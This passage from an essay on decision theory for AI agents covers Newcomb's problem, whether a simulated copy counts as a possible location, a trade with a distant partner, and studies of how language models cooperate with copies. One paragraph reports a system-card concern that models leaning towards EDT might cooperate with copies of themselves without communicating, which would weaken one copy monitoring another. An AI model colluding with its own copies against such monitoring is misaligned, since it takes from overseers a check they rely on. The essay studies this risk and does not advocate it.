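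Under this mixture, an AI can get less money because it is conscious and knows it. For example, two AIs might run the same program, one on special chips that make it conscious and one on an ordinary server that doesn't. Each AI's memory correctly records whether it is conscious. The predictor copies each AI, including this record, and runs the copy on an ordinary server. The unconscious AI counts the copy as a possible location and takes one box, as does its copy, so it gets $1,000,000. The conscious AI rules out being an unconscious copy and takes both boxes. Its copy consults the same record, which is false of the copy, and also takes both boxes, so the conscious AI gets $1,000.

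A defender might instead treat an unconscious AI's location as a useful fiction. The designer gives the machine weights for "being the simulation" and "being the original" because they lead to good choices, and nobody has to believe that the machine has a location in the sense that a person does. Taylor's theorem describes weights that work when the predictor runs copies. I think this is the best of the three answers, because it lets an AI work out its own choices without crediting it with a point of view. The defender concedes little, since the algorithm view claims only that running the algorithm is enough for the purpose of deciding. The two sides would still disagree about conscious agents, but they would differ only over the word "location" for unconscious ones.

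An AI may also not know whether it is conscious. This doesn't matter if it knows that the predictor ran an exact copy on similar hardware, because then either both are conscious or neither is. If neither is, the experience view gives no weight to either half of the payoff table. All the weight therefore comes from the case where both are conscious, and in that case the AI is equally likely to be the original or the simulation. So the AI should take one box even if it thinks it is probably not conscious. If the hardware differs, the AI needs to estimate how likely the copy is to be conscious *if* the original is.

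### A trade with a distant partner

The prize in Newcomb's problem is so large that even slight doubt about whether the predictor's model is conscious is enough to decide the agent's choice. An exchange with smaller stakes shows what happens when slight doubt isn't enough. Suppose an agent can help a partner who is too far away to talk to, but loses 1 unit by doing so. The partner has a model of the agent and sends the agent 3 units if the model helps. The agent's own choice comes too late to affect what the partner sends.

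If the agent is the original, cooperating costs it 1. If it is the model, cooperating brings the original 3, and the model's own payment is only simulated. With c as its credence in being the model, a causal reasoner cooperates when

c × 3 > (1 − c) × 1,

which is when c is above 1/4. If the partner ran an exact copy of a conscious AI, c is one half and the expected gain is 1. Both the agent and the model then cooperate, and the original ends up with 3 − 1 = 2.

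Suppose the partner's model is unconscious and the agent does not count it as one of its possible locations. Then c is zero, cooperating seems to lose 1 and gain nothing, and the agent declines. The model goes through the same steps and also declines, so the partner sends nothing and the agent gets 0 instead of 2.

An agent that is unsure whether the model is conscious needs far more confidence than in Newcomb's problem.

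| Credence that the model is conscious | Gain from cooperating, self-sampling | Gain from cooperating, self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 33⅓% | −0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10% | −0.80 | −0.64 |

Under self-sampling, an agent should accept this trade only if it gives the simulation more than a 50% chance of being conscious. Under self-indication, the threshold is 33⅓%. The corresponding thresholds for taking one box in Newcomb's problem are 0.2% and 0.1%. The woman who gave her emulation a 5% chance of being conscious should therefore take one box but turn down this trade.

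The partner may have good reasons not to create a conscious model. The model would live for only one decision, and the partner would presumably end its life afterwards. Suppose the agent's cooperation is worth 5 to the partner, so that the trade is worth 2 to each side. If the agent counts only conscious models as its possible locations, the partner must either create one or lose the trade.

The partner could reduce the number of conscious beings it creates by keeping its method secret. If it uses conscious models in just over half of its trades and agents know only that proportion, an agent that reasons by self-sampling will cooperate every time. This still creates about one conscious being for every two trades. The partner could also claim that its unconscious models are conscious, but an honest partner wouldn't, and an agent that knew of the incentive to lie might not believe it.

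An agent that holds the algorithm view doesn't pose this problem. The partner can strip the model down to just the decision algorithm, and the agent will still cooperate if it gives enough weight to being that model. Agents that follow EDT or FDT can cooperate without asking where they are.

The example gives someone building an AI to trade in this way a reason not to let its choices depend on whether its partners' models are conscious. If its choices did depend on this, partners would gain by making conscious models. Like Taylor's theorem, the example doesn't show where any agent is located.

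### How language models answer such questions

Several recent studies have put problems like these to large language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that the answers matter to developers because systems that lean towards EDT might cooperate with copies of themselves without communicating. This could make it riskier to use one copy to monitor another, though it might also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them. Anthropic cites earlier work in which language models that better understood what each theory recommends also tended to prefer EDT's answers.

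*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, found that seven leading language models all said they would take one box. They also all gave heads a credence of one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem, the answer that self-indication supports. When the opaque prize was cut to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, and the others did not. DeepSeek assumed a 99% accurate predictor and calculated an expected payoff of about $991 for one box and $1,010 for both. Grok calculated nearly the same figures but still chose one box.

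DeepSeek's switch is informative, although the test used few prompts and few repetitions. A causal reasoner with even odds of being the simulation would still take one box at this prize, with an expected gain of

½ × $1,001 − ½ × $1,000 = $0.50.

DeepSeek was apparently weighing how well its choice predicted the contents of the box, as EDT recommends, and not considering that it might be the simulation. A commenter suggested that language models take one box because they know that others can predict them perfectly. The author thought this plausible but noted that almost all language models produce partly random output, so a predictor could know only how likely each answer was.

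In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, by Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), nine language models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with ten trials for each setting. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0% similarity and always did at 100%, reaching full cooperation at similarity scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in seven of ten trials, and never above that.

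Kundu and colleagues also had another language model search the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Self-interest was an important justification throughout. Arguments that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. Concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. Some language models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not affect, even when the score was 100%.

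Some of this apparent reasoning from dependence persists when the score is uninformative. Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores when the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the score as noise, but at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. An agent that cooperates because of such a score isn't responding to whether anyone runs its decision algorithm.

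Training can push a language model the other way. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 repeatedly played against copies of itself, with the payoffs from the nested simulations example above. For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers, scored each by how it would do on average against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. An answer that defects scores higher than one that cooperates, whatever the mix of answers, so the training favours defection even though a group that always cooperates earns more than one that always defects.

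Before much of this training, Kimi noted in its reasoning on one prompt that the other player had the same weights and instructions, wavered, and concluded that it was in effect choosing for both. It did not ask which of the two it was. After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked directly which theory is correct. On a test of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed in the opposite direction. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi said yes in 0 of 20 trials before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. The experimenters designed the setting to produce the effect with few resources, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as the correct theory in all 100 trials.

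A language model also can't simply run itself to find out what a copy would do. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) tested whether language models could predict their own responses, and they did poorly. In one kind of error, a model predicted that it would reply "Hello Eliza, I am Bob" to a user who introduces herself as Eliza, when it would actually offer her help. A predictor with the model's weights could get the right answer by running the model, so it may know more about what the agent will do than the agent does.

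None of these studies tested whether consciousness matters. Their prompts described predictors, copies and similar players to language models, but did not vary whether the copy or simulation had experiences. A direct test could use the trade with a distant partner and change one sentence, saying either that the partner's model is conscious or that it runs the same reasoning without experience. Newcomb's problem would be less suitable, because a causal reasoner with even slight doubts would take one box in both versions. The changed sentence should also make no difference to a language model that applies FDT, so one trained towards CDT, such as the altered Kimi, would be a better subject.
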